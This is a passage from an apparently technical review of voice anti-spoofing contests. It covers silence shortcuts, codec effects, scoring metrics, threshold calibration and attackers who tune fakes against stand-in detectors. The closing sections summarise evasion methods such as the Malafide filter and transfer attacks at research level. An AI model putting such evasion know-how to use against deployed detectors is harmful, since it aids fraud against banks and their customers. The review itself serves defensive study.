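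On the telephone and deepfake tasks of the 2021 contest, the ten best entries did substantially worse on the hidden recordings from which the organisers had cut the silences. The drop was larger for speech synthesis than for voice conversion, which starts from a real person's recording and keeps its pauses.

*Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) measured how trimming silence affected detection of each of the 13 evaluation attacks. The equal error rate rose by 17 to 24 points on attack A10 but fell slightly on A17, the voice converter that was the hardest attack to detect in 2019. A17 may have been hard partly because detectors could not use silence to catch it.

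Silence may also explain some of the trouble with new speakers in 2021. Liu and colleagues scored each uncompressed recording only by the share of it that was not speech. With genuine speech from the 2019 collection, this score had an EER of 10.36% against all the spoofs. With genuine speech from the 2018 and 2020 contests, its EERs were 44.17% and 51.14%, about as good as guessing. The score also separated the 2019 speakers from the new ones, with EERs of 12% and 14%, although all of them were real people.

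The organisers suspect that detectors had partly learned to treat the amount of silence in the 2019 collection as a sign of genuine speech. Silence cannot have been the only cue, because the winner did much better than guessing on the new speakers.

### When silence is a fair clue

A detector can reasonably examine silence, because a real recording contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone that a synthesiser may not imitate well. Müller and colleagues therefore distinguish the content of the silence, which can be legitimate evidence, from its length, which in these contests was an accident of how people had prepared the data.

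The results on replayed speech support this distinction. Playing a recording back does not change the length of its pauses, but the best entries in the 2021 replay task also did notably worse without the non-speech parts, probably because they were using the echo and background noise in those parts.

Even legitimate evidence of a fake provides little security if a forger can easily get rid of it. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove the pauses. An attacker could also add room noise to avoid the exact digital silence that one team used to reject fakes in 2015. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) still uses software to trim silence from the 2019 contest and ASVspoof 5 data before training its detectors, because some synthesisers produce exact zeros where a real recording would have room noise.

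Trimming tests can overstate how much a network relies on the accidental clue in the pauses, because cutting out every pause also shortens the recording and removes legitimate evidence, which contributes to the increase in error. The test that used only the length of the opening silence does not have this weakness, because the network had nothing else to learn from.

### Shortcuts in newer detectors

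Researchers call an accidental clue of this kind a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a domain shift, in which something unrelated to whether the speech is genuine changes between training and use. A new telephone line is a domain shift, and it is likely to hurt almost any detector. A detector has learned a shortcut if it relies on a property that separates real from fake speech only because of how the training data was built. To test for a shortcut, the researchers change that property in the test recordings without altering the traces left by the synthesiser, then check whether errors increase.

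They applied the test to detectors built on XLS-R, a large pre-trained speech model. They padded the start or end of recordings with four seconds of silence or noise, filtered out some frequencies, added background noise and changed the volume. Overall, the padding did the most damage. For one detector trained on the 2019 data, padding only the spoofs multiplied the detection cost by 45 to 67, depending on the padding. The threshold stayed fixed, so all of the increase came from accepting more spoofs.

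The multiple is less dramatic given that the cost started at only 0.004 and ended at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The detector also processes only about four seconds of each recording, so padding at the start may have left almost no speech to analyze. Even so, it evidently scored many of the padded fakes as genuine.

Elabid and Arar used another pre-trained model, WavLM Base, without adapting it, and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. For classifiers trained on untrimmed 2019 speech, trimming only the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 points, depending on the layer. Pre-training on ordinary speech does not remove the shortcut, because the classifier can still learn it from the contest data.

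The ASVspoof 5 organisers knew about the problem. According to Rubio and colleagues, they trimmed the non-speech parts of the evaluation data and evened out the volume, but left the differences in silence and volume between genuine and fake recordings in the training data. A detector trained on that data can still learn to rely on these differences, which doesn't work in the evaluation. This may account for some of the high error rates in the closed condition. More training data can also make the problem worse. When Rubio and colleagues added the ASVspoof 5 training data to the 2019 data, silence separated genuine from fake recordings better in the combined set than it had before.

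Filling the training data with genuine speech from many sources would also be risky. Wang and colleagues argue that when the genuine recordings are uniform, the differences a detector learns are more likely to come from the forgery than from a microphone or a room. They propose keeping the training data controlled and drawing the genuine and spoofed speech in the test from different settings. The 2021 results support this kind of testing, but they also show that a detector trained on one uniform collection can learn to reject genuine speech recorded elsewhere.

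### Simulated and real replays

The real replays hidden in the 2019 test data let the organisers check whether success on simulated ones carried over. Nautsch and colleagues report these EERs:

| Detector | Simulated replays | Real replays |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (three networks combined) | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| Winner's best single network | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| Runner-up | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| First baseline (CQCC) | 11.04% | 12.73% |
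| Second baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The winner's error rate was about 1/28 of the CQCC baseline's on simulated replays but more than twice the baseline's on real ones. Combining three networks barely helped the winning team on the simulated replays and made its result much worse on the real ones.

The second baseline was just as simple, but its error more than doubled, so these results don't show that simple detectors are safer. The organisers had no explanation for why the CQCC features held up, and the real test was small, with 540 genuine recordings and 2,160 replays from three sites.

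The most likely cause was background noise. The simulated recordings, both genuine and replayed, had none, while the real ones contained ordinary meeting-room or office noise. Nautsch and colleagues found that results on real replays were closer to the simulated results in quieter rooms. If noise was the cause, the detectors were again tested on genuine speech unlike any in their training data. The published error rates do not show whether the detectors rejected more real people or accepted more replays.

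In 2021 the organisers reversed the comparison, ranking entrants on real replays and hiding a set of simulated ones in the test data. This time they measured the echo and background noise in the actual rooms and used them in the simulation, which should have made it more faithful. The ten best entries did much worse on the simulated recordings than on the real ones, and four of them had a detection cost above 0.99, meaning they were practically useless.

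Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulation lost some of the traces that real recording and playback equipment leaves. Simulation made detectors look far better than they were on real replays in 2019, but worse in 2021. Organisers therefore cannot correct for the gap by assuming simulated tests are always too easy.

### Telephone lines and compressed files

In the 2021 telephone task, genuine and spoofed speech passed through the same channels. Accuracy fell modestly on average. It fell less over connections that kept the higher frequencies of the voice, and more with GSM (an old mobile phone format) and calls over the public telephone network.

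The average hid poor detection of one attack over the public telephone network. Attack A18, a voice converter, was already hard to detect without transmission, with a median detection cost of about 0.4 among the ten best entries. Over the telephone network, the cost rose above 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. Testing attacks only on clean recordings, and telephone lines only with easy attacks, would have missed this.

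Ordinary file compression did little harm to detection in the deepfake task. Low-quality mp3 files caused more errors than high-quality ones, but quality made no such difference for the other two formats, m4a and ogg. Compressing a file twice in different formats, as might happen when somebody copies a clip from one website to another, caused only slightly more errors than compressing it once as ogg.

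In ASVspoof 5, the most difficult recordings for detectors were those compressed with Encodec, alone or together with mp3. Encodec is a neural codec, a compression program in which one neural network turns short stretches of sound into a sequence of codes and another rebuilds the sound from them. The best closed-condition entry had a detection cost of 0.35 on Encodec recordings, and the second-best had 0.55. The three best open-condition entries stayed below 0.2.

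Compression can make genuine speech look fake or make fakes harder to recognise. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* by compressing only the genuine speech in one test and only the spoofs in another. At low data rates, the codecs DAC and Encodec mainly made genuine speech look fake. X-Codec mainly made fakes harder to recognise.

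Compressing both real and fake speech with DAC at 0.5 kilobits per second gave the detector AASIST an EER of 63%, so it tended to score fake speech as more genuine than real speech. That data rate is extremely low compared with the 13 kilobits per second that GSM uses. The error fell as the data rate rose.

### Whether compressed genuine speech still counts as genuine

Neural codecs make fake speech harder to define as well as to detect, because many recent speech synthesisers use them too. Such a synthesiser predicts a sequence of codes, which the codec's decoder turns into sound. A phone app that compresses a real person's call may use the same decoder, so real and fake speech can carry the same traces.

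Developers have made this worse by the way they train detectors. The companies behind many codec-based synthesisers keep them private, so developers often lack examples of the fakes. As a substitute, they pass genuine speech through a codec and label the result as fake. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested three detectors trained in this way and four others. They compressed both the genuine and the spoofed speech of the 2019 evaluation data with seven neural codecs, and separately tested the detectors on fakes from codec-based synthesisers. The table shows EERs:

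| Detector | Trained on codec output labelled as fake | 2019 speech, original | 2019 speech, average over seven codecs | Fakes from codec-based synthesisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | No | 0.83% | 7.54% | 42.23% |
| XLS-R-SLS | No | 0.24% | 6.21% | 24.26% |
| CLAD | No | 1.11% | 6.94% | 44.57% |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | No | 3.81% | 9.28% | 44.9% |
| W2V2-AASIST | Yes | 3.81% | 17.59% | 9.9% |
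| MMS-300M | Yes | 0.69% | 29.47% | 5.5% |
| XLS-R-2B | Yes | 0.15% | 30.23% | 3.67% |

The detectors that were best at catching codec-based fakes performed worst on compressed speech. On another data set, XLS-R-2B's error rate rose from 1.01% on the original recordings to 51.2% after neural compression. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that these detectors had learned to associate codec traces with fake speech.

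Their broader claim that neural codecs degrade detection far more than ordinary compression holds less well for the other detectors. Compressing the 2019 speech to 12 kilobits per second with mp3, AAC or Opus raised AASIST's EER to 13.13%, higher than its average with the neural codecs.

The alternative is to label compressed genuine speech as genuine. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) compared the two choices using speech from ASVspoof 5 and six codec-based synthesisers. It first tested two detectors whose training data contained fakes from four of the synthesisers but no compressed genuine speech. Their EERs were about 10% when the genuine test speech was uncompressed and 21% to 22% when it had passed through a codec. EERs were highest, at 16% to 31%, for the three codecs whose synthesisers were in the training data, and only 9% to 11% for a codec that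 was new to the detectors. Training on a synthesiser's fakes had thus made the detectors more likely to mistake genuine speech for fake when it had passed through the same codec.

The better label depended on the codec. For DAC, a codec designed for faithful compression, labelling the output as fake made both detectors worse, even on uncompressed genuine speech. Labelling it as genuine reduced errors on compressed speech by about nine points and did not hurt detection of the synthesiser that uses DAC.

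Mimi is a codec suited to speech generation. Labelling its output as genuine cut errors on compressed speech by about 11 points, but raised the EER on the synthesiser that uses Mimi by 7 points for one detector and 12 for the other.

ASVspoof 5 defined a spoof by its origin, so a real person's speech still counted as genuine after compression. This makes sense for a bank, which wants to know whether the customer is speaking and has no reason to care how the phone compressed the call. But a detector receives only the audio, which may not reliably show where it came from. Replay attacks already posed a similar problem, since a replayed recording is real human speech and counts as a spoof only because someone played it back.

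Besides compression, Wang and colleagues mention speech enhancement, another ordinary process that now uses neural networks. It removes noise from a recording and can leave traces like those of a synthesiser. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors on many data sets, includes enhanced genuine speech, and the detector in its benchmark classified 82% of it as fake.

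## How scoring hides failures: averages and thresholds

A contest reduces hundreds of thousands of scores to one number per team, and a detector with a serious weakness can still score well. Pooling many attacks can hide a near-total failure on one of them. Every ASVspoof ranking so far has also set the threshold after seeing the correct answers, which can give a good score to a detector that would accept every spoof once deployed. The organisers moved from the equal error rate (EER) to a tandem cost in 2019 and to a simpler detection cost in 2024, but they still chose the threshold in hindsight.

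### What the equal error rate leaves out

The EER depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the recordings, as Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*. Suppose we rescale all the scores in a way that keeps their order, for instance by halving them or squeezing them between 0 and 1. Every threshold on the new scale accepts exactly the same recordings as some threshold on the old one. The rescaled detector can therefore reach the same pairs of error rates, including the pair where the two rates are equal, which gives the EER. This means a detector's scores can be meaningless as absolute numbers without affecting its EER.

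The EER is also measured at a threshold that few banks would choose. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, point out that nearly all callers to a telephone bank are genuine, so a bank would want to reject far fewer of them than the EER threshold does. Two detectors with the same EER can perform very differently at the bank's threshold. In a hypothetical example, both have an EER of 4%, but when the bank rejects only 0.1% of genuine callers, one accepts 10% of spoofs and the other 60%.

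They also objected that a detector with a lower EER does not necessarily make the whole verification system more reliable. The EER counts every missed spoof equally, even one that the verification software would reject anyway because the spoof does not resemble the customer.

Despite these objections, the EER is still popular. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a contest on deepfake audio that has been through compression and similar processing. The contest uses the EER as its main measure for simplicity and consistency with earlier contests.

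### Judging the detector and the verifier together

The tandem cost scores the two programs working in sequence. The detector rejects suspected spoofs, the verifier checks the voices of the remaining callers, and a caller gets in only by passing both. The system can reject a real customer at either step, admit an ordinary impostor or admit a spoof. Each mistake has a penalty and each type of caller an assumed frequency, and the tandem cost is the average penalty per call.

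For the 2019 contest the organisers fixed the verifier and let entrants change only the detector. The cost then reduces to

tandem cost = C0 + C1 × (share of genuine samples rejected) + C2 × (share of spoofs accepted)

where both shares are the detector's. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, explain the constants:

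- C0 is the cost of the verifier's own mistakes, which remains even if the detector is perfect.
- C1 is the price of rejecting a customer times the frequency of customers, minus C0, because a caller whom the detector turns away can no longer cause a mistake at the verifier.
- C2 is the price of admitting a spoof, times the frequency of spoofs, times the share of spoofs that the verifier would accept.

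The organisers divide the result by the cost of a useless detector that accepts everybody or rejects everybody, whichever cost is lower. Kinnunen and colleagues compare such a detector to a door lock that opens with any key or with none. A score of 1 therefore means that the detector is no better than a useless one.

The tandem cost has its own weaknesses. It assumes that the detector and the verifier make mistakes independently, and it requires knowing how well each attack fools the verifier, which a bank does not know in advance. Kinnunen and colleagues had no formula for the best pair of thresholds, so they left calibration for later work.

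### One bad attack in a good average

Suppose a detector accepts 1% of the spoofs from each of nine attacks and 50% of those from a tenth. Its average acceptance rate is 5.9%, which is the success rate of a forger who picks one of the ten attacks at random. A forger who has found the tenth attack succeeds half the time, and has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

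Something similar happened with synthetic and converted speech in 2019. The second-placed entry had a pooled tandem cost of 0.1104, but its cost on A17, the voice converter that was hardest to detect, was 0.7778. A perfect detector would have scored 0.0627 pooled and 0.4218 on A17.

These figures are hard to compare because the organisers divided them by different amounts. The table works backwards from the published scores, the verifier's EER of 2.48% and the assumed prices and frequencies (the same prices as in ASVspoof 5, with spoofs making up 5% of calls):

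| | All 13 attacks | A17 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spoofs the verifier accepts | 77% | 7% |
| Cost per call with no detector | 0.410 | 0.061 |
| Cost per call with a perfect detector (C0) | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Cost per call with the second-placed entry | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| Second-placed entry's published score | 0.1104 | 0.7778 |

The bank's expected loss is nearly the same in both columns. A17 fools the detector far more often than most attacks, but the verifier stops 93% of its fakes. The published score is much worse on A17 because the detector had less loss to prevent and prevented only 38% of it, compared with 95% across all attacks.

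Besides the pooled cost, Nautsch and colleagues reported each entry's cost on its worst attack, which for all the leading entries was A17. Ranking by this cost changes the order. The better of the two simple baselines scored 0.6571 on A17, worse than the winner but better than the other four leading entries and all five of the best single detectors. In the contest itself, 27 of the 48 teams had a lower EER than this baseline.

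Ranking by the worst attack has drawbacks too. The score depends on which attacks the organisers included, and adding attacks can worsen it but never improve it, so results from different rounds would be even less comparable. It can also still overstate how well a system would perform in use. Nautsch and colleagues calculated each worst-case score at the best threshold for that attack, whereas a bank has to use one threshold for all attacks.

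### The detection cost of ASVspoof 5

The main track of ASVspoof 5 tested detectors without a verifier, since call centres, forensic laboratories and social media companies often don't have one. This simplified the metric to the share of genuine samples rejected, multiplied by a fixed weight β of 1.90, plus the share of spoofs accepted. Accepting one spoof counts ten times as much as rejecting one genuine sample, but genuine samples are 19 times as common, so their rejection rate has more weight.

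A detector that accepts everything still scores 1, while one that rejects everything scores 1.90.

The new formula hardly changed the ranking. The first three entries in each condition would have finished in the same order under the EER. With β close to 2, the threshold with the lowest cost usually lies near the one where the two error rates are equal, and the cost there is 2.9 times the EER. For the open-condition winner this gives 0.0751, and its official cost was 0.0750. The bigger change in 2024 was that the organisers also published the cost at a threshold they had fixed in advance.

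### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

An earlier experiment had already shown how much this could matter. Kinnunen and colleagues took the two best entries in each part of the 2019 contest and calculated their tandem cost at the best threshold in hindsight, then at the threshold that worked best on the development data:

| 2019 entry | Best threshold in hindsight | Threshold from development data | Perfect detector |
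|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and converted speech, winner | 0.0367 | 0.3260 | 0.0304 |
| Synthetic and converted speech, runner-up | 0.0785 | 0.4989 | 0.0304 |
| Simulated replay, winner | 0.0715 | 0.0718 | 0.0628 |
| Simulated replay, runner-up | 0.0740 | 0.0769 | 0.0628 |

(The first column differs from the official costs because the researchers also chose a better threshold for the verifier.)

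For synthetic and converted speech, the winner's cost rose nearly ninefold. The development data contained only attacks that were also in the training data, and a threshold that worked for them did not work for 11 new ones. For simulated replay, the threshold carried over almost perfectly, probably because all the replays came from one simulation procedure. A development set is therefore useful for choosing a threshold only to the extent that it resembles the data the system later faces.

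In ASVspoof 5 the organisers derived the threshold from β instead. This works if scores are calibrated. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, explains calibration in terms of probability: of the recordings that a detector rates as 90% likely to be genuine, about 90% should be genuine. The organisers wanted the equivalent for the log-likelihood ratio, the score Λ that compares how probable a recording is under the genuine and the spoof hypotheses. If a recording has a ratio of e^s, accepting it is cheaper on average whenever β × e^s is greater than 1, which means whenever

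s > −ln β = −ln 1.90 ≈ −0.64

The threshold is below zero because the assumed error penalties and frequencies favour genuine callers. The detector should accept a recording even if it is more typical of a spoof, as long as it is less than 1.9 times as probable under the spoof hypothesis as under the genuine one.

These are the results of some of the leading entries at both thresholds, as Wang and colleagues published them in 2024:

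| Condition | Team | Official rank | EER | Cost at best threshold | Cost at preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | T45 | 1 | 2.59% | 0.0750 | 1.0000 |
| Open | T27 | 3 | 3.42% | 0.0937 | 0.1375 |
| Open | T43 | 5 | 4.04% | 0.1149 | 0.5729 |
| Open | T13 | 6 | 4.50% | 0.1301 | 0.1415 |
| Closed | T32 | 1 | 8.61% | 0.2436 | 0.9956 |
| Closed | T24 | 3 | 10.43% | 0.2975 | 0.2976 |

T45 separated genuine speech from spoofs better than any other entry in the open condition, but at the preset threshold of −0.64 it was no better than having no detector. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so it accepted every recording.

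The scores were likely probabilities, and converting them to log-odds largely solves the problem. A score y becomes ln(y / (1 − y)). A suspicious recording with a score of 0.1 moves to ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.2, which is below the threshold, so the detector now rejects it. A recording with a score of 0.9 moves to +2.2 and still passes. The detector now rejects every recording with an original score below about 0.34. When Wang and colleagues applied this conversion, T45's costs fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. Its EER stayed at 2.59% because the conversion does not change the order of the scores.

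T27 avoided the problem by calibrating its scores before submission with logistic regression, which learns from labelled recordings how to shift and stretch scores so that they behave like log-likelihood ratios. T27's cost was 47% higher at the preset threshold than at its best threshold, while T45's was 13 times as high.

T45 was not necessarily a bad detector, because the organisers had encouraged calibrated scores but not required them, and the ranking ignored calibration. A company would also quickly notice that its detector was accepting everything. T43 is perhaps a better warning. Its preset threshold was bad but not absurd, and a customer who had seen only its EER of 4.04% would have had no reason to expect a detection cost five times the best achievable.

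### Calibration on unfamiliar recordings

Converting T45's scores was easy because somebody could see what was wrong with them, but keeping scores calibrated when the recordings change is much harder. Zhou and Wang tested a published detector, built on a pre-trained speech model and trained on the 2019 data, that had an EER of 0.21% on speech from that contest. They set the threshold on that speech and applied it to the In-the-Wild clips of politicians and celebrities. The detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine clips and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes. Its EER on the same clips was 11.2%, which might suggest that it still worked moderately well.

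On a sample of the 2021 deepfake data, the EER was 7.9%, but the same threshold rejected 33.9% of genuine speech. In both cases, genuine speech from an unfamiliar source scored too low, as it had with the 2021 contest entries.

Zhou and Wang then tried seven corrections that need no labelled recordings from the new source. None improved the EER by more than 1% in relative terms, and those that keep the scores in the same order cannot change it at all. The correction that worked best on the In-the-Wild clips treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then reset the threshold between them. This cut the share of genuine clips rejected to 47.3%, but it accepted 1.5% of the fakes.

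On the 2021 sample, the same method accepted every spoof. About 96% of that sample was fake, so even the top quarter of scores came mostly from fakes, and the method placed its threshold among them. A defender who uses this correction needs a rough idea of how many spoofs to expect, which a bank may not have. The study tested only one detector, so the size of the errors may not be typical, but the proof about the EER applies to any detector.

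A threshold can also fail when attacks change. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) examined ways of adjusting thresholds so that detectors treat men and women equally. When the attacks differed from those used to set the thresholds, the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine speech flagged as fake, rose above 70%. The study concluded that defenders need to recalibrate whenever the attack changes. Even with familiar attacks, setting thresholds to give men and women the same false-alarm rate reduced the share of spoofs caught from 97–99% to 84–92% for detectors trained mostly on women's voices.

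### When spoofs are rare

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alarms can be false when spoofs are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 genuine calls and 100 spoofed ones, and its detector, about as good as T27, misses 3.3% of spoofs and wrongly flags 3.3% of genuine calls. It flags about 97 spoofs and 3,300 genuine callers, so only about 3% of the flagged calls are spoofs.

On the ASVspoof 5 test data, which had about four spoofs for every genuine recording, 99% of the recordings flagged by the same detector would be spoofs. The two error rates are identical in both cases because each is a share of its own class. Only the ratio of genuine recordings to spoofs changes, and a contest's mix of recordings doesn't show how many genuine callers there are for every spoof in real use.

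Under the contest's error costs, the bank would be better off without this detector. Accepting all 100 spoofs would cost 100 × 10 = 1,000, while using the detector would cost 3,300 for the rejected customers and about 33 for the roughly three spoofs that still get through. At this threshold, the detector would be worth using only if an accepted spoof cost at least about 34 times as much as a rejected customer. That is plausible for a bank that could lose thousands on a fraudulent transfer and can send flagged callers to a member of staff instead of hanging up, but less so for a shop's order line. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers that screen requests to AI models, where genuine users also usually far outnumber attackers.

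The bank could instead use a more lenient threshold. With 1,000 genuine calls for every spoof, β rises from 1.90 to 100 and the threshold falls from −0.64 to −4.6. The detector should then reject a recording only if it is at least 100 times as probable under the spoof hypothesis as under the genuine one. To catch 97% of spoofs and have spoofs make up half of the flagged calls, the detector could reject only about 0.1% of genuine callers. The EER does not show whether it can do that.

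Kinnunen and colleagues found a similar effect in the 2019 results. The second-placed entry had an EER of 1.86%, but when they assumed that only one call in a thousand was a spoof, its tandem cost was barely below 1. The attacks were too rare for even a good detector to lower that cost much.

### Ranking by a preset threshold

The organisers are considering ranking teams by calibration-sensitive measures, as speaker verification contests already do. The practical reason is that customers have to set the threshold before the calls arrive. A ranking that ignores calibration also gives teams no incentive to work on it. In the open condition of 2024, 14 of the 34 entries had a preset-threshold cost of exactly 1.0000, and one had a higher cost.

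There is a good argument for keeping the hindsight figure as well. A high cost at the preset threshold may mean that a detector cannot separate genuine speech from spoofs, or only that its scores are on the wrong scale. Wang and colleagues note that the first fault can take long and expensive experiments to fix, while the second may need only rescaling. If organisers published only the preset cost, researchers might overlook a detector like T45, which separated the classes best.

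A single preset threshold also imposes one set of assumptions, such as 5% spoofs, that may suit few real users. One alternative is Cllr, the cost of the log-likelihood ratio, which rewards scores that are useful across a wide range of assumptions about how serious each error is and how often spoofs occur. Lower values are better, and a detector with a Cllr of 1 or more is no better than tossing a coin. T27 had a Cllr of 0.19 and T45 had 0.79.

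If the 2024 open condition had been ranked by cost at the preset threshold, T27 would have won and T13 would have come second. An anonymous team that officially finished 12th would have come third. Its cost was 0.1669 at the preset threshold and 0.1665 at the best one, so its calibration held up on the evaluation attacks, none of which were in the data that teams received.

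## Contests in which attackers adapt to the detectors

Some forgers know nothing about the detector and use a tool that was missing from its training data. Others keep adjusting their fakes until these pass a detector of their own that probably resembles the real one. The most dangerous forgers submit fakes to the real detector, see which ones it accepts and try again. People who try to get past the safeguards on AI models differ in the same way.

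Almost all the contests described so far tested detectors only against forgers using an unfamiliar tool. The organisers made the fakes in advance, and nobody changed them in response to being caught by an entrant's detector. The main exceptions are ASVspoof 5, whose attackers practised on stand-in detectors, and a few contests in which some teams made fakes for other teams to detect.

### Stand-ins and filters in ASVspoof 5

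For ASVspoof 5, the organisers split their audiobook recordings into three parts. One group of volunteers used the first part to build speech synthesisers, and the organisers used the results to train stand-in detectors and stand-in verification software. A second group used the second part to build more synthesisers and voice converters, tested the cloned voices on the stand-ins and tuned their systems. They then cloned the speakers in the third part to make the fakes for the development and evaluation data. In earlier rounds, the organisers only checked that the attacks fooled verification software.

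Wang and colleagues list AASIST and RawNet2 among the stand-in detectors. These were also the contest's two baselines, and the organisers trained the stand-ins and the baselines on much the same data. The attackers had therefore practised on detectors similar to the baselines, which probably explains part of the baselines' error rates of 29% and 36%. The organisers point to the lower-quality recordings and the more advanced attacks. If practice on the stand-ins did matter, the winner's large margin over the baseline slightly overstates how much better its detector was.

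For seven of the 16 evaluation attacks, the organisers also passed the fakes through filters. Three attacks used Malafide, three used Malacopula, and one used both. Malafide targets the spoof detector. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes the filter as a fixed change to the sound, a little like an equaliser setting, which the attacker tunes once for a given synthesiser. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review of the field, the filter removes traces of the synthesiser that detectors rely on too heavily. In the 2023 experiments, it raised detectors' error rates about tenfold, even when the attacker had no access to the target detector.

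Malacopula, an attack from a 2024 paper of the same name, targets the verification software. It alters a fake voice so that the software measures it as closer to the victim's, without taking the detector into account.

The results mostly followed this division. In the closed condition of the main track, which tested detectors on their own, Malafide raised the detection cost substantially for the better half of the entries, and Malacopula raised it less. In the second track, where entrants also had to verify the speaker, Malacopula raised the median detection cost by more than 0.1, a large increase given that the winner's cost over all attacks was 0.28. A25, a voice converter, was the least effective of all the evaluation attacks against the organisers' verification software, but it became more of a threat once they added Malacopula.

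In the open condition, filtered attacks were still generally harder for entrants to detect than ordinary ones, but the gap was far smaller. Panariello and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that systems combining verification with a detector built on a pre-trained speech model resisted Malafide better than others.

The attacks hardest to detect, MaryTTS in the closed condition and YourTTS in the open one, were both unfiltered. Against the better half of the entries, one of these two free programs would have worked better than any of the seven filtered attacks.

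Unusually, the winner of the closed condition had a lower detection cost on two attacks, A27 and A30, when the organisers added Malacopula. Wang and colleagues report this without giving a reason. The filter may leave traces of its own that this detector happened to pick up. The winning team had also trained on filtered speech, which may have made its detector less dependent on details that a filter can remove. Both explanations are guesses, and the second would explain why the filter did no harm but not why it helped.

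### How far practice on a stand-in carries over

An attacker who practises on a stand-in detector needs the fakes to fool the real one too, an effect researchers call transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer among 60 detectors of deepfake images. The researchers altered fakes to fool one detector and then tried them on the others. The altered fakes succeeded 7% of the time on average with the weaker of two methods and 20% with the stronger. The success rate was 64% when the researchers combined both methods and assumed the attacker chose the best stand-ins. They excluded stand-ins with exactly the same base network or training data as the target.

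The 64% depends on a choice of stand-in that an attacker could make only by seeing the real detector's answers, while the averages are what an attacker would get by choosing at random. A real attacker would probably do better than the averages, because fakes transferred more often between detectors with the same training data, pre-training or family of designs, and an attacker can often guess these.

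The design of voice detectors is getting easier to guess. The five best open-condition entries in ASVspoof 5 all used one of two families of pre-trained speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Wang and colleagues worry that this similarity means research is running out of new ideas. It also means that a stand-in detector a forger builds on one of these models has a good chance of resembling the target.

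The closed condition may have had a similar weakness, because its rules made every entrant train on data from the same source as the stand-ins' data. If shared training data helps voice attacks transfer as it does image attacks, some of the gap between the closed and open conditions came from the rules rather than detector quality.

*FoeGlass* (2026) automates the search for synthetic speech that fools detectors. In nearly all cases, the fakes it found by attacking one detector fooled other detectors at a higher rate than fakes made without a search. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 data were relatively hard to fool with fakes from VITS, a synthesiser that appears in those data.

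### Voice contests with two sides

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run two series of contests in which teams compete as attackers and defenders. One is the game track of the ADD voice challenges, which Yi, Fu and colleagues (2022) describe in *ADD 2022*. Fourteen teams generated speech in the voices of ten given speakers, reading given texts. The organisers checked that the speech was intelligible and resembled the right speaker, so that nobody could win by submitting noise. They scored each team by its deception success rate,

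deception success rate = W / (A × N)

where A is the number of fakes, N the number of competing detectors and W the number of times a detector wrongly accepted a fake. The best team reached 93.8%, the average was 56.1% and the lowest was 25.6%.

These rates depend on the detectors as much as on the fakes. The organisers set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate, so a poor detector accepted many fakes and raised every team's score.

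The detection teams had two rounds. The second test set was the first one plus 4,000 recordings, apparently all from the generation teams. The official average error rose from 20.7% to 43.1%, but this greatly exaggerates the damage because the organisers counted a missing submission as an error of 100%. Leaving out teams that missed a round gives a fairer picture. The table does this for 2022 and for the second contest, in 2023:

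| Equal error rate | 2022, round 1 | 2022, round 2 | 2023, round 1 | 2023, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall winner | 8.6% | 11.1% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| Average of teams in both rounds (19 in 2022, 26 in 2023) | 13.5% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| Average of the organisers' baselines (6 in 2022, 3 in 2023) | 15.6% | 19.7% | 40.0% | 56.6% |

In 2022, 16 of the 19 teams did worse in the second round, and the average error rate rose by 2.6 points. The rivals' fakes made up only about 3% of the recordings, so detectors must have missed many of them to raise the error rate that much.

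The 2023 contest also gave the attackers two rounds, and both detection rounds included their fakes. For the second round, the organisers released a detector, a version of RawNet2, for the generation teams to attack (Yi, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *ADD 2023*). Results against it counted towards those teams' scores, along with results against the competing teams' detectors.

Success against the released detector poorly predicted success against the others. The second-placed team fooled the released detector with 77% of its fakes but fooled the competing detectors only 28% of the time. The third-placed team fooled the released detector with 23% of its fakes and the competing detectors 52% of the time. Across the 11 teams in the second round, the correlation between the two rates was only 0.36.

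Most attackers did not do better on a second attempt either. Among the ten teams that generated fakes in both rounds, the average success rate against competing detectors fell from 35.6% to 32.6%. Four teams improved, including the winner, which went from 38% to 50%. The competing detectors had changed between rounds, so a team could make better fakes and still fool fewer of them.

The detection results suggest that the defenders did adapt. All three baselines got much worse in the second round, while 18 of the 26 teams got better. But the organisers also replaced one collection of genuine speech with recordings of emotional speech between rounds, while the rivals' fakes stayed at 36% of all the fakes, according to a longer article on the contest (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Unfamiliar genuine speech had caused most of the trouble in the 2021 voice contest, and it may have hurt the baselines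 here.

### Face contests with two sides

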